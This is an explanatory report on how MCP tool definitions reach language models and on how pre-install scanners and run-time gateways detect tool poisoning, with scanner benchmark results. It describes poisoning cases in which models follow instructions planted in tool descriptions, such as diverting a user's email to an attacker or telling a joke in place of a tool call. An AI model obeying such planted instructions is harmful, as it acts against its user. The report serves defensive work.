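# Scanning agent tool definitions before installation or inspecting them at run time

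## What is a tool definition, and how does it reach the model?

An AI agent is a program that lets a language model take actions, such as querying a database or sending an email. The model chooses an action, and the surrounding software carries it out. Each available action is called a tool. A model's training does not cover which tools a particular company has connected, so it gets this information from tool definitions, which are short texts that the tools' providers write. A provider can make the agent act against its user by putting a harmful instruction in a definition, either from the start or after someone has approved it.

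Organisations can scan a tool's definition once, before they install the tool or add it to a company catalogue, or they can run a gateway, a program between the agent and its tools that reads the definitions each time they pass through. What either check can catch depends a good deal on how the definitions reach the model.

Most of the public evidence concerns the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that AI applications use to list and call tools that separate programs provide. MCP is very widely used. Its main software libraries are downloaded close to half a billion times a month, according to the project's announcement of its latest revision (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

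### Client, server and model

In MCP, a server is a program that offers tools. The AI application, such as Visual Studio Code or Claude Desktop, creates one client for each server it connects to. The client exchanges messages with the server and passes what it receives to the application. The model reads the text that the application supplies and writes text back, but never contacts a server itself. When the model's text contains a tool request, the client forwards it to the server.

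The Model Context Protocol documentation describes two kinds of server, local and remote. A local server is a program on the user's own machine, and the client reaches it over stdio, the standard input and output channels that an operating system gives every program. It usually comes as a package that a reviewer can open, but its messages stay on that machine, where network equipment can't monitor them. A remote server runs on someone else's computers, and the client reaches it over HTTP, the protocol of the web. Sentry, an error-monitoring company, runs its official server this way. A remote server's messages do cross a network, but the operator keeps the code and can change it without anyone installing anything.

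Here is a definition for an invented tool that converts money:

```json
{
  "name": "convert_currency",
  "description": "Converts a sum of money at today's rate.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "amount": { "type": "number" },
      "from": { "type": "string", "description": "Code such as EUR" },
      "to": { "type": "string", "description": "Code such as USD" }
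    },
    "required": ["amount", "from", "to"]
  }
}
```

The model uses a tool's name to call it and the description to decide when to call it. The input schema lists the arguments, their types and which are required. Each argument can have its own description, which the model also reads. The official Model Context Protocol specification also allows a display title, icons, an output schema, and annotations about the tool's behaviour. It requires clients to treat the annotations as untrusted unless they trust the server.

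The conversion runs in server code that the model does not see. Nothing in the message format ensures that the description matches what that code does.

### From the developer to the model

A developer writes the text of a tool definition. In a demonstration server from *MCP*, on the security blog Embrace The Red, the description is the comment at the top of a Python function. The developer then uploads the server to a public package store such as npm or PyPI, publishes it as a Docker image, or runs it at a web address. Anyone who can open the package can inspect the definitions at this stage. If the server is remote and closed, an outsider has to connect to it and request them.

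Next, the developer may list the server in a registry. According to the Model Context Protocol documentation, the official MCP Registry, still in preview, holds metadata about each server: its name, where to find it and how to start it. A Model Context Protocol sample entry contains a one-line description of the server but no tool definitions, so someone who reviews only the listing has not seen the text that will reach the model. The registry verifies that the publisher controls the GitHub account or web domain in the server's name, but it leaves security scanning to the package stores and to the marketplaces that build on its data. A marketplace or a company catalogue can start the server, fetch the tool definitions and inspect them before admitting the server.

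To install a server, a user or administrator adds an entry to a configuration file, giving the command that starts a local server or the address of a remote one. A scanner can work from that entry alone. MCP-Scan, which the security company Invariant Labs released with *Introducing MCP-Scan* (2025), reads the configuration files, connects to the servers listed in them and retrieves the tool descriptions for analysis.

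Some clients then ask the user to approve the new tools. The user can inspect them at this point, but often not fully. Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025) pointed out that users typically see a simplified version of a description, while the model gets all of it. The notice also used the term "rug pull" for a harmful change that a provider makes after the user has approved the tools.

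When the application needs the tools, the client sends the server a tools/list request. The server returns its full list of tool definitions, over several pages if the list is long. At this point, a gateway can read, change or block the definitions the server has just sent to this client. The reply also includes a time limit for reusing the list, and the list may vary with the user's permissions.

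According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes*, the revision of 28 July 2026 removed protocol sessions, so each request now stands alone instead of following an opening handshake. Inspecting tools "every session" therefore now means inspecting them each time a client fetches the tool list.

The application combines the lists from all its servers and places them in the model's context, which is all the text the model receives as input before generating its next words. Embrace The Red got Claude Desktop to reproduce the relevant part of its system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation, and found the server's titles, descriptions and parameter names there. A stranger's text therefore appears alongside the application's own instructions and the definitions from every other server. The application and whoever runs the model can inspect all of this text, but a gateway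 in front of one server can inspect only that server's definitions.

Tool definitions can take up a large share of the context. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* (2025) describes an example in which the definitions of 58 tools from five servers took up about 55,000 tokens (word fragments used to measure the length of text) before the conversation began. Partly to save this space, some applications now load definitions only when they are needed. In the method described in Anthropic's *Tool search tool*, the context at first contains a search tool and perhaps a few frequently used tools. When the model searches, the system loads the full definitions of the best matches, up to five by default. Anthropic's Agent SDK, a kit for building agents, now uses tool search by default, with some exceptions.

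Tool search reduces how many definitions the model reads, but it gives providers some influence over which ones. It searches tool names, descriptions and argument descriptions, all of which the server supplies. A developer who wants the model to read a definition can presumably fill it with likely search terms, and Anthropic recommends keywords as a way to make legitimate tools easier to find. The application still sends every definition in full to Anthropic's API with each request, so a check at that point can cover definitions the model hasn't loaded.

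To convert euros, the model outputs the tool's name and arguments, which the client sends to the server in a tools/call request. Under the Model Context Protocol specification, the client should show a person the arguments before the call, and that person should be able to refuse it. The server runs its code and returns the tool output, which the client passes to the model as more text. The client or a gateway can inspect both the arguments and the output, but by then the definition is already in the model's context.

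### Other text from the same server

A check that covers only the tool list misses other content a server can put before the model. The least conspicuous is the server's optional "instructions" field, which explains in plain language how to use the server. Since the July revision, the server returns this field in response to a server/discover request, as described in Model Context Protocol's *Discovery* (2026). Clients don't have to send that request, and they vary in how they use the field, with some inserting it into the system prompt. A post on the project's blog, Model Context Protocol (2025), advised that clients let users see the field and switch it off.

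The same post reports a small test of the field's effect. Its author ran 40 code reviews in Visual Studio Code with GitHub's server, some with an instruction to leave comments in three steps and some without it. The published results cover two models. GPT-5-Mini followed the three steps in 8 of 10 sessions with the instruction and 2 of 10 without it. Claude Sonnet 4 followed them in 9 of 10 with it and 10 of 10 without it. The samples are tiny, the instruction was benign, and the models date from 2025, so the percentages deserve little weight. Still, a line of server-supplied text greatly changed which tools one of the two models used, and a malicious server could use the same field.

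Servers also supply prompt templates. The user selects a template, but the server writes it, as the Model Context Protocol documentation notes. Servers supply resources too, such as files and database records, that an application can add to the context. Error messages are another way for a server to send text to the model, since clients should pass on a tool's execution errors so that the model can correct its next attempt.

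### Tool poisoning

Tool poisoning means placing instructions in a tool definition that make the model act against its user's interest. Invariant Labs introduced the term in April 2025, and Embrace The Red published a harmless demonstration. The demonstration server offers one tool, message_of_the_day, which returns a random greeting. The tool's description also asks the model to first tell a joke about hacked AI systems in the voice of a pirate, and then not to use the tool. When the user asked for the message of the day, Claude told the joke and never called the tool. The server changed Claude's behavior just by sending its tool list, without running the function that produces greetings.

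This is why approval of individual calls is a weak defence. The security company Trail of Bits, in *Jumping the line* (2025), described the order of events: the client connects, fetches the descriptions and adds them to the context, all before the first moment at which anyone could approve or refuse a call. A user who refuses every call to a poisoned tool still has an agent that has read the poisoned description. (With tool search the reading happens later, when the definition loads, but that too comes before any call to the tool.)

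An agent usually has several tools, and the description of one can include instructions about another. In an experiment by Invariant Labs, one server offered a trusted tool for sending email and another offered a bogus tool for adding numbers. The adding tool's description contained an instruction to the model to send all email to a certain address, supposedly for technical reasons. Cursor, a coding application, sent the mail there even when the user had named a different recipient. The user had no reason to distrust the email tool, and only the recipient's address in its arguments showed that the mail was being diverted. A user who read that address before approving the call could have stopped it, provided the client displayed it.

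None of this is specific to MCP. Embrace The Red got a similar result from ChatGPT's Actions, an earlier way to connect outside services, because the model also has to read a provider's description to use those tools.

Models do not always follow poisoned tool descriptions. The MCPTox benchmark of August 2025 tested such descriptions against 45 real servers and 20 models, and The Hacker News (2026) reports success rates of up to 72.8 percent. Because that figure is a maximum rather than an average, and the models are more than a year old, it is a poor estimate of how often the attack works today, but it does show that models in ordinary use could follow poisoned descriptions most of the time. In 2026 guidance on the attack, Microsoft's incident-response team advises companies to treat tool descriptions as system prompts and review any change to them accordingly, which seems right because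 the descriptions end up in the model's context.

### The scale of the traffic

An invented company with 5 servers, 60 tools and 200 agent sessions a day illustrates how much text there is to inspect. An agent session here is one piece of work with the agent from start to finish, unrelated to the protocol sessions that the July revision abolished. If every agent session fetches each server's list once, the company's clients make 1,000 fetches a day and receive 12,000 definitions, nearly all of them copies of the same 60. Reusing stored lists would lower both numbers. If the definitions have the same average length as those in Anthropic's similar example of five servers and 58 tools, the company's 60 definitions would total about 57,000 tokens.

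## How does a scan before installation work, and how well does it detect problems?

A scan before installation reads a server's tool definitions once, before any agent does. For the invented company above, that means 60 definitions in total instead of 12,000 a day. With so little to read, the scanner can take minutes on each server and also examine the source code if the publisher has released it.

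Scanners have performed poorly so far. They missed many of the malicious servers that researchers built to test them. When other researchers ran eight scanners on tens of thousands of ordinary published servers, nearly every server was flagged by at least one scanner.

### From configuration file to report

MCP-Scan, which Invariant Labs released in April 2025, follows the usual steps. The security company Snyk now maintains it under the name Agent Scan.

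The scanner first looks in the configuration files of about a dozen applications, including Cursor and Claude Desktop, and lists the servers it finds there. By default, it therefore checks servers that the user has already added. To check a server before adding it, the user can write its entry into a separate file and point the scanner at that file.

Next, the scanner requests the tool definitions. It can connect to a remote server and ask for the list directly. A local server has to be running before it can send its list, so Agent Scan starts it with the command in the configuration file. This is a serious weakness because a malicious server can do its damage while starting up, before it sends any definitions, as Zhao, Liu and colleagues pointed out in *When MCP Servers Attack* (2025).

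Agent Scan now displays the command and asks for consent before it starts each local server. The user has to decide before seeing any scan results for the server, and the command may be little more than a package name. If the user declines, the server never starts, and the results record an error instead of a verdict. No one is present to consent during an automated build, so the operator has to skip this step with an option that Snyk named "dangerously-run-mcp-servers". Snyk recommends scanning unfamiliar servers inside a container or a virtual machine, which limits what the start-up code can reach.

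Other scanners read the source code without running it. That avoids the start-up problem, but the scanner must be able to parse the programming language. In *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities*, Huang, Huang and Milani Fard (2026) tested their tool, mcp-sec-audit, on nine deliberately vulnerable servers. From the code alone, it flagged both Python servers but none of the seven written in JavaScript, which it could not yet parse.

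The simplest way to scan a definition is to check its text against a set of rules, such as a search for the phrase "do not tell the user" or for the path of a file that holds passwords. Rules are fast and give the same answer every time. However, an attacker can get past them by rewording the instruction, and they may flag a harmless definition that contains the same words.

A scanner can also use a classifier, a small model trained to label text as malicious or harmless. Of the eight scanners that An, Wu and colleagues compared in *Rethinking MCP Security* (2026), Aira Security's mcp-armor partly relies on one. Many more use a model judge, a general language model instructed to assess whether a definition is suspicious. A judge can detect an instruction even when no rule covers its wording. But Zhao and colleagues found one model-based scanner's results unstable and noted that careful disguise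 could defeat it.

Agent Scan runs some checks on the user's machine and sends tool names and descriptions to Snyk's servers for the rest. A company whose internal tools have revealing descriptions may not want that. The original MCP-Scan also looked for descriptions on one server that referred to tools on another, as in the experiment with the diverted email. Invariant Labs also built in pinning, which stored a hash of each definition so that a later scan could detect a change.

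The last step is deciding how to act on the findings. Agent Scan reports them and leaves that decision to the user. A company can enforce the result by running a scanner in its build pipeline, the automated process that tests software before release, and failing the build when a finding exceeds a chosen severity. Cisco, whose scanner assigns severity levels, describes this use.

### Cisco's MCP Scanner

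Cisco's *MCP Scanner* has three engines that a user can run together or separately. The first applies rules written in YARA, a text-matching language that malware researchers often use. The second has a language model judge the material, and the third sends it to Cisco's AI Defense service. The scanner runs as a command-line program or as a web service that other software can call. It also checks for reliability problems, such as poor handling of timeouts.

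Cisco presented the scanner as a way to catch threats in definitions and metadata that code-only tools missed. It has since added an engine that, when the source is available, analyses how a server's code behaves. For a closed remote server, the scanner can use only its other engines, which rely on what the server sends, and a gateway can read that too.

### What became of MCP-Scan's proxy mode

MCP-Scan used to inspect live traffic as well. Invariant Labs' *MCP-Scan* documentation describes a scan that runs only when the user starts it and a proxy that stays in the background and reads messages as they pass. The proxy added a local gateway to the configuration files and removed it on exit. It could block calls or outputs that contained secrets or broke a rule the user had written, without sending anything to an outside service.

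Snyk appears to have dropped the proxy by April 2026. The package page for *mcp-scan* version 0.4.2 still documents it, but Ecosyste.ms' *Snyk Agent Scan*, a copy of the documentation from 7 April 2026, doesn't mention it, and the current version offers only the commands `scan`, `inspect` and `help`. Agent Scan has a background mode that rescans a company's machines at regular intervals and reports to a central console. This mode doesn't inspect traffic between the client and the server, so a company that wants that needs another product.

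### What registries check

A registry can scan each server once for all its users. The official MCP Registry verifies publishers but doesn't scan their servers, so it has no scan results to update when a server changes.

The official registry lists only some of the available servers, according to An and colleagues. Most servers reach users through third-party markets, each with its own listing policy. Zhao and colleagues wrote in 2025 that three of the dedicated hosting sites, Smithery, MCP.so and Glama, had not yet set up robust auditing. A marketplace that wants to use Agent Scan needs an arrangement with Snyk, which treats bulk scanning through its standard interface as abuse and blocks the account.

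Some company catalogues do more, such as the registry described in HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Securing AI agents*, which runs Cisco's scanners when someone registers a server. It applies YARA rules and a model judge, then stores the results and shows them to the registry's users. Someone can also rescan a server on demand. Unless the company schedules rescans, a server that changes after admission keeps its old result until someone requests a new scan.

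### Malicious servers built for a test

Zhao and colleagues wrote a program that assembles malicious servers from ready-made parts, and used it to generate 120 of them, ten for each of twelve types of attack. The attacks were in tool definitions, launch settings, start-up code, tool code, tool outputs, or the resources and prompt templates that a server can also supply. The researchers then ran two scanners, MCP-Scan and AI-Infra-Guard, on all 120 servers. AI-Infra-Guard, made by the Chinese technology company Tencent, uses a language model to inspect configuration files and source code.

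MCP-Scan detected 4 of the 120 servers. This is a poor measure of how well it reads definitions, because it checked only tool descriptions and how information could flow between tools, and most of the attacks were elsewhere. All four servers it caught had poisoned tool descriptions, and the test included ten servers of that type. Four out of ten is a fairer score for the job MCP-Scan was built to do, but it is still low and comes from a tiny sample.

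AI-Infra-Guard detected at least 63. It found all ten servers with malicious start-up code and eight of the ten with dangerous launch settings. It did much worse on text, catching four of the ten poisoned tool descriptions, two of the ten harmful tool outputs and none of the misleading descriptions of whole servers. Access to the code therefore helped a great deal with attacks in code but gave no visible advantage with poisoned descriptions. These results are a year old and AI-Infra-Guard was using GPT-4o, so a stronger current model might well do better at judging the text.

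Huang and colleagues report a higher detection rate for definitions. They ran mcp-sec-audit, which searches for keywords and patterns, on 491 samples from MCPTox, the benchmark of poisoned tool descriptions, and it detected 367 (75 percent). They also claim a rate of 100 percent, but that counts only the samples that contain the indicators the tool looks for. Its most common finding was that a definition involved writing files, which many harmless tools also do. The tests included no set of harmless servers, so they don't measure how often the tool raises false alarms.

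The tool's severity ratings are also a problem. In the MCPTox test, the tool rated 92.3 percent of the samples as low risk and the rest as medium. Huang and colleagues suggest failing a build when the tool rates a server as critical. A company that followed this suggestion would have admitted every poisoned definition in the benchmark, including the ones the tool had flagged.

### Tens of thousands of published servers

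To study servers that developers have published for general use, An and colleagues collected entries from ten markets and package stores. Removing repeated addresses left 64,611 unique servers, a collection they called MCPZoo.

Getting these servers to run was difficult. The researchers used language-model agents to write installation files, start each server in a container and request its tool list, with up to five attempts. This worked for 37,288 servers, or 57.7 percent. Only 2,428 of those ran from the developer's own container file without changes. Nearly two-thirds of the failures came from something outside the server, such as a missing account credential. A company that plans to use a server will usually have the credentials, but a marketplace that wants to scan everything it lists will have the same problem.

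The researchers then ran eight scanners, one of them in two modes, on the servers that had started. Overall, 96.89 percent of the servers got a flag from at least one scanner, and none got a flag from all eight. The rate was almost the same, 97.66 percent, among popular servers with more than 5,000 GitHub stars. A company that refused every server with a flag from any scanner could install only about 3 percent of the servers tested.

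Reviewers checked whether the alerts on a sample of 100 flagged servers were correct. They accepted an alert only if the evidence showed concrete vulnerable behaviour or an unsafe path that data or commands could actually take. They confirmed 40 percent of the 685 alerts. The average of the scanners' individual rates, with each scanner weighted equally, was 45.53 percent. Some false alerts reported leaked credentials because a tool's input schema had a field named "token", when the field was only for the user to enter one.

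The researchers also tested the scanners on 38 servers with flaws listed in CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. They scored each scanner only on the cases it could process and was designed to assess. On average, the scanners detected 24.17 percent of those cases.

| Scanner | What it examines | Servers flagged | Sampled alerts confirmed | Known vulnerable servers found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
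| MCPScan (Ant Group) | Source code and tool descriptions | 80.0% | 45.5% | 26 of 35 |
| AI-Infra-Guard, static mode (Tencent) | Source code | 43.3% | 57.0% | 16 of 34 |
| AI-Infra-Guard, dynamic mode (Tencent) | Results of test calls | 61.0% | 10.4% | 2 of 34 |
| Agent Scan (Snyk) | Tool descriptions | 45.9% | 28.2% | 16 of 32 |
| MCP Scanner (Cisco) | Tool descriptions | 26.5% | 24.6% | 7 of 33 |
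| mcp-armor (Aira Security) | Tool descriptions, prompts, resources | 40.6% | 20.3% | 4 of 21 |
| nova-proximity (Nova Hunting) | Tool descriptions, prompts, resources | 8.8% | 52.8% | 0 of 4 |
| mcp-gateway (Lasso Security) | Tool descriptions and public data about the server | 2.6% | 96.9% | 0 of 35 |
| McpSafetyScanner | Results of test calls and published attack methods | 0.5% | 74.0% | 0 of 26 |

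The names are confusingly similar. Ant Group's MCPScan is a different program from Invariant Labs' MCP-Scan, which appears in the table as Agent Scan.

The last column mostly concerns flaws in code. Nine of the ten vulnerabilities behind it let an attacker run commands or code or obtain credentials, and An and colleagues classed only one as prompt injection. Honest developers make such mistakes, and the tool descriptions of their servers can look normal. The 24.17 percent figure is therefore weak evidence of how well scanners detect tool poisoning, but it does show that scanning descriptions alone is a bad way to look for vulnerable code. Agent Scan found half of the vulnerable servers it assessed, but it also raised at least one alarm about 46 percent of all servers, so part of its success may be coincidence.

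*MCP Safety Audit* (2025) introduced McpSafetyScanner and called it accurate because its report caught exploits that the same paper had demonstrated. In MCPZoo, however, the scanner detected none of the 26 known vulnerable servers it assessed.

The figures for flagged servers and confirmed alerts include problems in both code and definitions. The closest figure for definitions alone is the share of servers each scanner flagged for prompt injection, a category that includes tool poisoning. Agent Scan flagged 0.72 percent and Cisco's scanner flagged 22.20 percent, although both read tool descriptions. The two products define the category somewhat differently, but that is unlikely to explain a thirtyfold gap.

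Most of Agent Scan's alerts concerned other risks, including combinations of tools that could leak data or run commands, so its 28 percent score for confirmed alerts probably reflects those more than its ability to recognise a poisoned description. *AgentBound* (2025) summarises an earlier, much smaller test in which MCP-Scan flagged tool poisoning in about four of 73 servers (5 percent). A flag is only an alert, so none of these percentages shows how common poisoned definitions are.

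The scanners also often flagged different servers. For each pair of scanners, An and colleagues calculated what share of the servers flagged by either one were flagged by both. The average was 15.66 percent, and 5.98 percent for prompt injection alone. Part of the reason the overlap was low is that some scanners flagged far more servers than others. McpSafetyScanner flagged 176 servers and Ant Group's MCPScan flagged 28,220, so their overlap could not exceed about 0.6 percent even if MCPScan had flagged all 176.

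Even the best-matched pair, AI-Infra-Guard's dynamic mode and Ant Group's MCPScan, overlapped by only 47.80 percent. If each had flagged servers at random at the same rate, they would have overlapped by about 53 percent. Agreement between these two is therefore no reason to take a flag more seriously.

The study is a limited test of the products. The researchers used default settings and gave every scanner that needs a language model the same one, Qwen3-235B, so a vendor's preferred model might produce different results. They tested Cisco's rules and model judge on tool descriptions, without its AI Defense service or its code analysis. They recommend using scanner reports to decide what to examine first, which seems to be the most the results can support.

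### What scanning early makes possible

Even a weak scanner is more useful before installation than at run time, because there is time to act on its alerts. If the rate in MCPZoo holds, roughly three out of four of Agent Scan's findings will be wrong. Checking them by hand is tedious but manageable for a company with five servers to approve, whereas a program that automatically blocked tools on the same alerts would keep interrupting legitimate work. Slow methods are also practical before installation. In the test by Zhao and colleagues, AI-Infra-Guard took around ten minutes per server, which is far too long for an agent waiting for a tool list.

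A reviewer may also have the code before installation. A gateway reads only messages, so it can't detect start-up code that copies a user's files and sends them elsewhere. AI-Infra-Guard caught all ten servers with malicious start-up code by inspecting the package. A reviewer can also use the code to check whether a tool's behavior matches its description, which Zhao and colleagues recommend that server platforms do.

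A reviewer can also run the server in isolation. In its dynamic mode, mcp-sec-audit starts a server in a container, sends hostile inputs to its tools and records the commands it runs, the files it touches and the network connections it makes. Huang and colleagues report that this mode flagged all nine of their vulnerable servers, including the seven JavaScript servers that the tool had missed when it only read the code. But five of the JavaScript servers received the same score, 60.7 out of 100, although one had outdated packages, another had a deceptive name and a third had malicious tools. The monitor may have been reacting to something that all JavaScript servers do when they run, rather than to their flaws.

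If the reviewer rejects a server after an isolated scan, the server's code never runs on an employee's machine and its definitions never reach the company's agents. Scanning an unfamiliar local server directly on a work computer removes this protection, because the scan starts the server.

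## How does a gateway inspect tool lists at run time?

When a client requests a tool list through a gateway, the server's answer reaches the gateway first. The gateway can compare each definition with an approved copy, scan anything new, and change or withhold the list before the model reads it. Because it can do this at every fetch, it can catch a definition that changed after the pre-install scan.

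Many products sold as gateways never read tool definitions, and no vendor discussed below documents that its gateway checks them at every fetch by default. How well such checks work depends heavily on the attack. MCP-Guard, a research gateway, detected over 99 percent of the attacks in its developers' own test but about 6 percent of the hardest attacks in an outside test.

### One tool list, step by step

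When an agent at the invented company starts work, its client requests a server's tool list. The gateway forwards the request and holds the response. It looks up each tool's pin, the stored hash of the definition that a reviewer approved. A hash is a short code calculated from a text, and changing even one character of the text changes the code.

If the hashes match, the tool passes without a scan. If the tool has no pin, or its definition has changed, the gateway scans the text with rules, a classifier or a model judge, just as a pre-install scanner would. The company's policy then determines what happens to the tool:

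```
on each tools/list request:
    response = forward the request to the server
    if the gateway cannot parse or check the response:
        return an error                        # fail closed
    for each tool in the response:
        if hash(tool) equals pin(server, tool name):
            keep the tool                      # approved, unchanged
        else:                                  # new or changed
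            findings = scan(tool)
            log the tool and the findings
            apply the company's policy:
                pass:        keep the tool
                remove:      delete it from the list
                quarantine:  delete it and ask a person to review it
                block:       return an error instead of the list
    return the remaining list to the client
```

The gateway can scan the company's 60 definitions once and then only compare hashes until a definition changes. It has to put each definition into a standard form before hashing it, because a server may send the same fields in a different order. It also shouldn't replace a pin automatically when a definition changes, or the changed definition will count as approved at the next fetch.

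MuleSoft's *MCP Schema Validation Policy* documents a commercial version of this procedure. The gateway compares every tools/list response from the server with a trusted set of tools pinned in the company's catalogue. It can report a pinned tool whose name, description, schemas or annotations have changed. It can also report an unpinned tool, with a special warning if the name is within two single-character edits of a pinned one, as "send_emial" is of "send_email". It can also search the text for signs of prompt injection. For each kind of finding, an administrator chooses whether the gateway logs it, removes the tool or replaces the whole list with an error.

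MuleSoft rates the comparison with the pin as the most reliable of these checks and the search for injected instructions as the least reliable. All three are off by default. Unless an administrator raises the limit, the gateway examines only the first 200 tools in a response and lets the rest through with a note in the log. A malicious server could presumably put a poisoned tool after 200 harmless ones. The policy supports MCP revisions only up to June 2025.

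The same product offers a stricter option, where the gateway answers tools/list requests from the approved copy without querying the server, so a changed description can't reach the model. But when a provider makes a legitimate change, agents keep using the old definition until someone updates the catalogue.

A gateway has to apply the same steps to every later tool list. Under the July 2026 revision, a client can send a subscriptions/listen request to open a long-lived stream, over which the server can announce changes to its tool list. The client then sends another tools/list request to get the new definitions. A gateway that inspected only the first list would let these definitions through uninspected. Because there is no opening handshake to trigger an inspection, the gateway has to recognise the tools/list requests themselves.

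Some gateways also store lists that a server marks as public and reuse them for many clients until the server's time limit, called the time to live (TTL), runs out. Körbächer (2026) warns in *A platform team's guide to MCP 7-28* that a poisoned definition in such a store reaches every client until then. A gateway should therefore inspect a list before storing it.

### Three products called a gateway

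Agent Security Index's *MCP gateway vs MCP scanner* (2026) lists 18 security products: 13 gateways, four scanners and one that is both. It defines a gateway as a product that controls which agent or user can call which tool, and a scanner as one that looks for tool poisoning. These definitions fit many of the products, but vendors use "gateway" for three different functions.

Some gateways route requests and check permissions. Microsoft MCP Gateway, for example, routes requests to servers on Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines, and handles authorisation. A gateway that does only this can check whether an employee may use the email server, but it passes on that server's tool definitions without inspecting them.

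Marketing language can obscure whether a gateway inspects tool lists or only tool calls. DZone's *Part 2*, a tutorial from September 2026, describes an open-source proxy called agentgateway that checks a caller's identity and role. The proxy then passes the call to a separate guardrail program that blocks "poisoning attempts". Here, poisoning means hostile code in a tool name that an agent sends to a server. The guardrail examines outgoing calls, so it protects the server from the agent.

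Other gateways enforce a list of allowed tools. With ServiceNow's AI Gateway, a reviewer enables a server's tools one at a time, and the gateway refuses calls to any tool that isn't enabled. A company using the gateway can have new tools activated automatically or held for review. Docker's *MCP Security* recommends strict lists of allowed tools as a defence against tool poisoning.

A gateway has to remove a poisoned tool from the list as well as refuse calls to it. In the experiment with the diverted email, blocking calls to the adding tool would not have stopped the attack if its poisoned description had stayed in the list. A list of allowed names still gives no protection if an approved tool changes its description but keeps its name.

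The remaining gateways read the tool definitions themselves. MuleSoft's does this once an administrator turns the checks on. Several research systems also read the definitions. *MCP-DPT* (2026), a survey of MCP defences, describes one of these, MindGuard, which looks for definitions that distort the model's planning even when the agent never calls the poisoned tool.

A buyer can find out what a product does by asking what happens when a tool's description changes but its name stays the same. General claims of coverage are less helpful. *MCP-38* (2026) compared five scanners and proxies with its own list of 38 kinds of threat and found that together they covered at most 18. The two it classed as proxies, from Akto and Promptfoo, mainly filtered requests, prevented data leaks, monitored traffic and enforced permissions.

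### What the Mcp-Method and Mcp-Name headers show

The July 2026 revision copies some facts about each request into HTTP headers, the labelled lines that come before the body of a message. The Mcp-Method header gives the operation, such as tools/list or tools/call. The Mcp-Name header gives the particular tool, resource or prompt, and clients must include it only when they call a tool, read a resource or fetch a prompt. A request for a tool list begins like this:

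```http
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
MCP-Protocol-Version: 2026-07-28
Mcp-Method: tools/list
```

Google, which helped design these headers, points out that they let a gateway route, limit and log requests without opening the body. Before the revision, the gateway had to decode every message to enforce a rule such as "no more than ten database queries a minute per customer".

A gateway can rely on the headers only if the server checks them against the body. A server that reads the body must reject a request whose headers disagree with it, which prevents a client from naming one tool in the headers and calling another. Servers that follow older revisions don't have to do this. Körbächer therefore recommends that gateways confirm the protocol version before relying on the headers, and that they reject older requests or send them to a gateway that reads the body.

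The headers describe the request, while the tool definitions come back in the body of the response. A gateway that reads only headers can therefore record that a client fetched a tool list, but not what the list contained. A gateway that inspects definitions can still use the headers to choose which exchanges to inspect. Local servers that communicate over stdio have no HTTP headers, so their gateway has to read the messages themselves.

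A server can also mark an argument in a tool's input schema so that clients copy its value into a header. If a database tool marks its "region" argument, a gateway can block queries to a certain region without opening the request body. Whoever writes a definition therefore decides which arguments equipment along the route can read, and Körbächer recommends reviewing every mark. Because the mark is part of the input schema, a pin that covers the schema will reveal any change to the mark.

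### What three products inspect by default

Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, IBM's ContextForge and Docker's MCP Gateway all place controls between agents and tools. Of the three, only one part of Microsoft's toolkit is documented as inspecting tool definitions by default, and it does so only when a server starts.

Microsoft's *Securing MCP* (April 2026) states that the toolkit scans tool definitions before the agent sees them and flags or blocks poisoned ones. In practice, this depends on how a developer assembles the toolkit's parts. Microsoft's draft specification *MCP Security Gateway* (2025) describes a gateway that inspects tool calls and outputs, and a separate scanner that inspects definitions.

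Microsoft's *Tutorial 07 — MCP Security Gateway* places scanning at "design time". Its example code scans the tool definitions, stores their hashes and then sets up the gateway. To inspect lists that arrive later, a developer has to write code that calls the scanner again.

The scanner looks for invisible characters, hidden comments, encoded text, known injection phrases and suspicious schema fields, such as a required argument called "system_prompt". It also flags tool names that closely resemble those on another server. Microsoft supplies only sample rules and advises companies to load their own in production. The tutorial's example rule file treats any web address and the words "you are" as suspicious, which would flag many harmless descriptions.

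The draft specification rates changes to tool definitions inconsistently. Its rug-pull check compares hashes of the description and the input schema, and rates any difference as critical. A separate drift detector rates a changed description as informational and a removed tool as critical. The drift detector's ratings make sense for an engineer worried about broken software, but a company that ignored its informational alerts could miss a poisoned description.

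The drift detector also accepts the first list it receives as its baseline, so later lists are compared against any definition that was poisoned from the start. Under the specification, if a comparison fails, the detector sets a baseline and reports no change. The specification describes this as failing closed, but the detector is treating an unchecked list as normal.

The exception is a package for Microsoft's .NET platform. It scans a server's tools at startup and by default stops the server from starting if any are unsafe, according to Microsoft's *Announcing Agent Governance Toolkit MCP Extensions for .NET* (2026), which calls this "a startup gate, not a per-call runtime step". The package runs inside the server, so the server's developer has to install it. It can help a company check the servers it builds, but the publisher of a malicious server can leave it out.

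ContextForge relies on plugins, which an administrator has to switch on. A January 2026 version of IBM's *Plugin Framework* lists six points at which a plugin can act: before and after the gateway fetches a prompt template, calls a tool or fetches a resource. None covers the tool list. IBM planned to add points before and after a server's registration, which would suit checking tool definitions, but had not yet built them. Each plugin can block a violation or only log it. IBM says the 1.0.0 beta has more than 35 security plugins, so a current installation may differ.

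Docker's gateway runs servers in containers. By default, it logs tool calls and blocks messages that appear to contain passwords or other secrets, according to Docker's list of options. Neither measure checks tool definitions for instructions. The gateway can also verify the signature on a server's image, which helps establish where the image came from but not whether its descriptions are safe. A company can add interceptors, its own programs that run before or after a tool call. According to *Securing MCP Servers*, a mirrored copy of the gateway's documentation, Docker's catalogue is responsible for checking tool descriptions when Docker builds the image.

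### Tests of MCP-Guard and similar detectors

*MCP-Guard* (Xing, Qi and colleagues, 2025) describes a proxy that inspects text in three stages. The proxy first applies fast rules, such as a search for the path of a folder that holds access keys, and blocks the text at once if a rule finds a serious problem. A classifier trained on examples of attacks then scores the text. Finally, a language model labels the text "safe", "unsafe" or "unsure", and if the label is "unsure", the proxy uses the classifier's score to decide.

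The researchers trained the classifier on 80 percent of a set of 2,153 attack samples and 3,105 harmless tool descriptions. They tested it on the rest, which their results imply was 432 attacks and 621 harmless descriptions. They also tested three existing tools, all using the language model GPT-4o-mini.

| Detector | Attacks detected | Harmless descriptions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| MCP-Guard, rules only | 38.9% | 0.6% |
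| MCP-Guard, classifier only | 93.5% | 2.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini alone | 97.0% | 5.8% |
| MCP-Guard, all stages with GPT-4o-mini | 99.5% | 6.4% |
| MCP-Scan | 85.6% | 0.2% |
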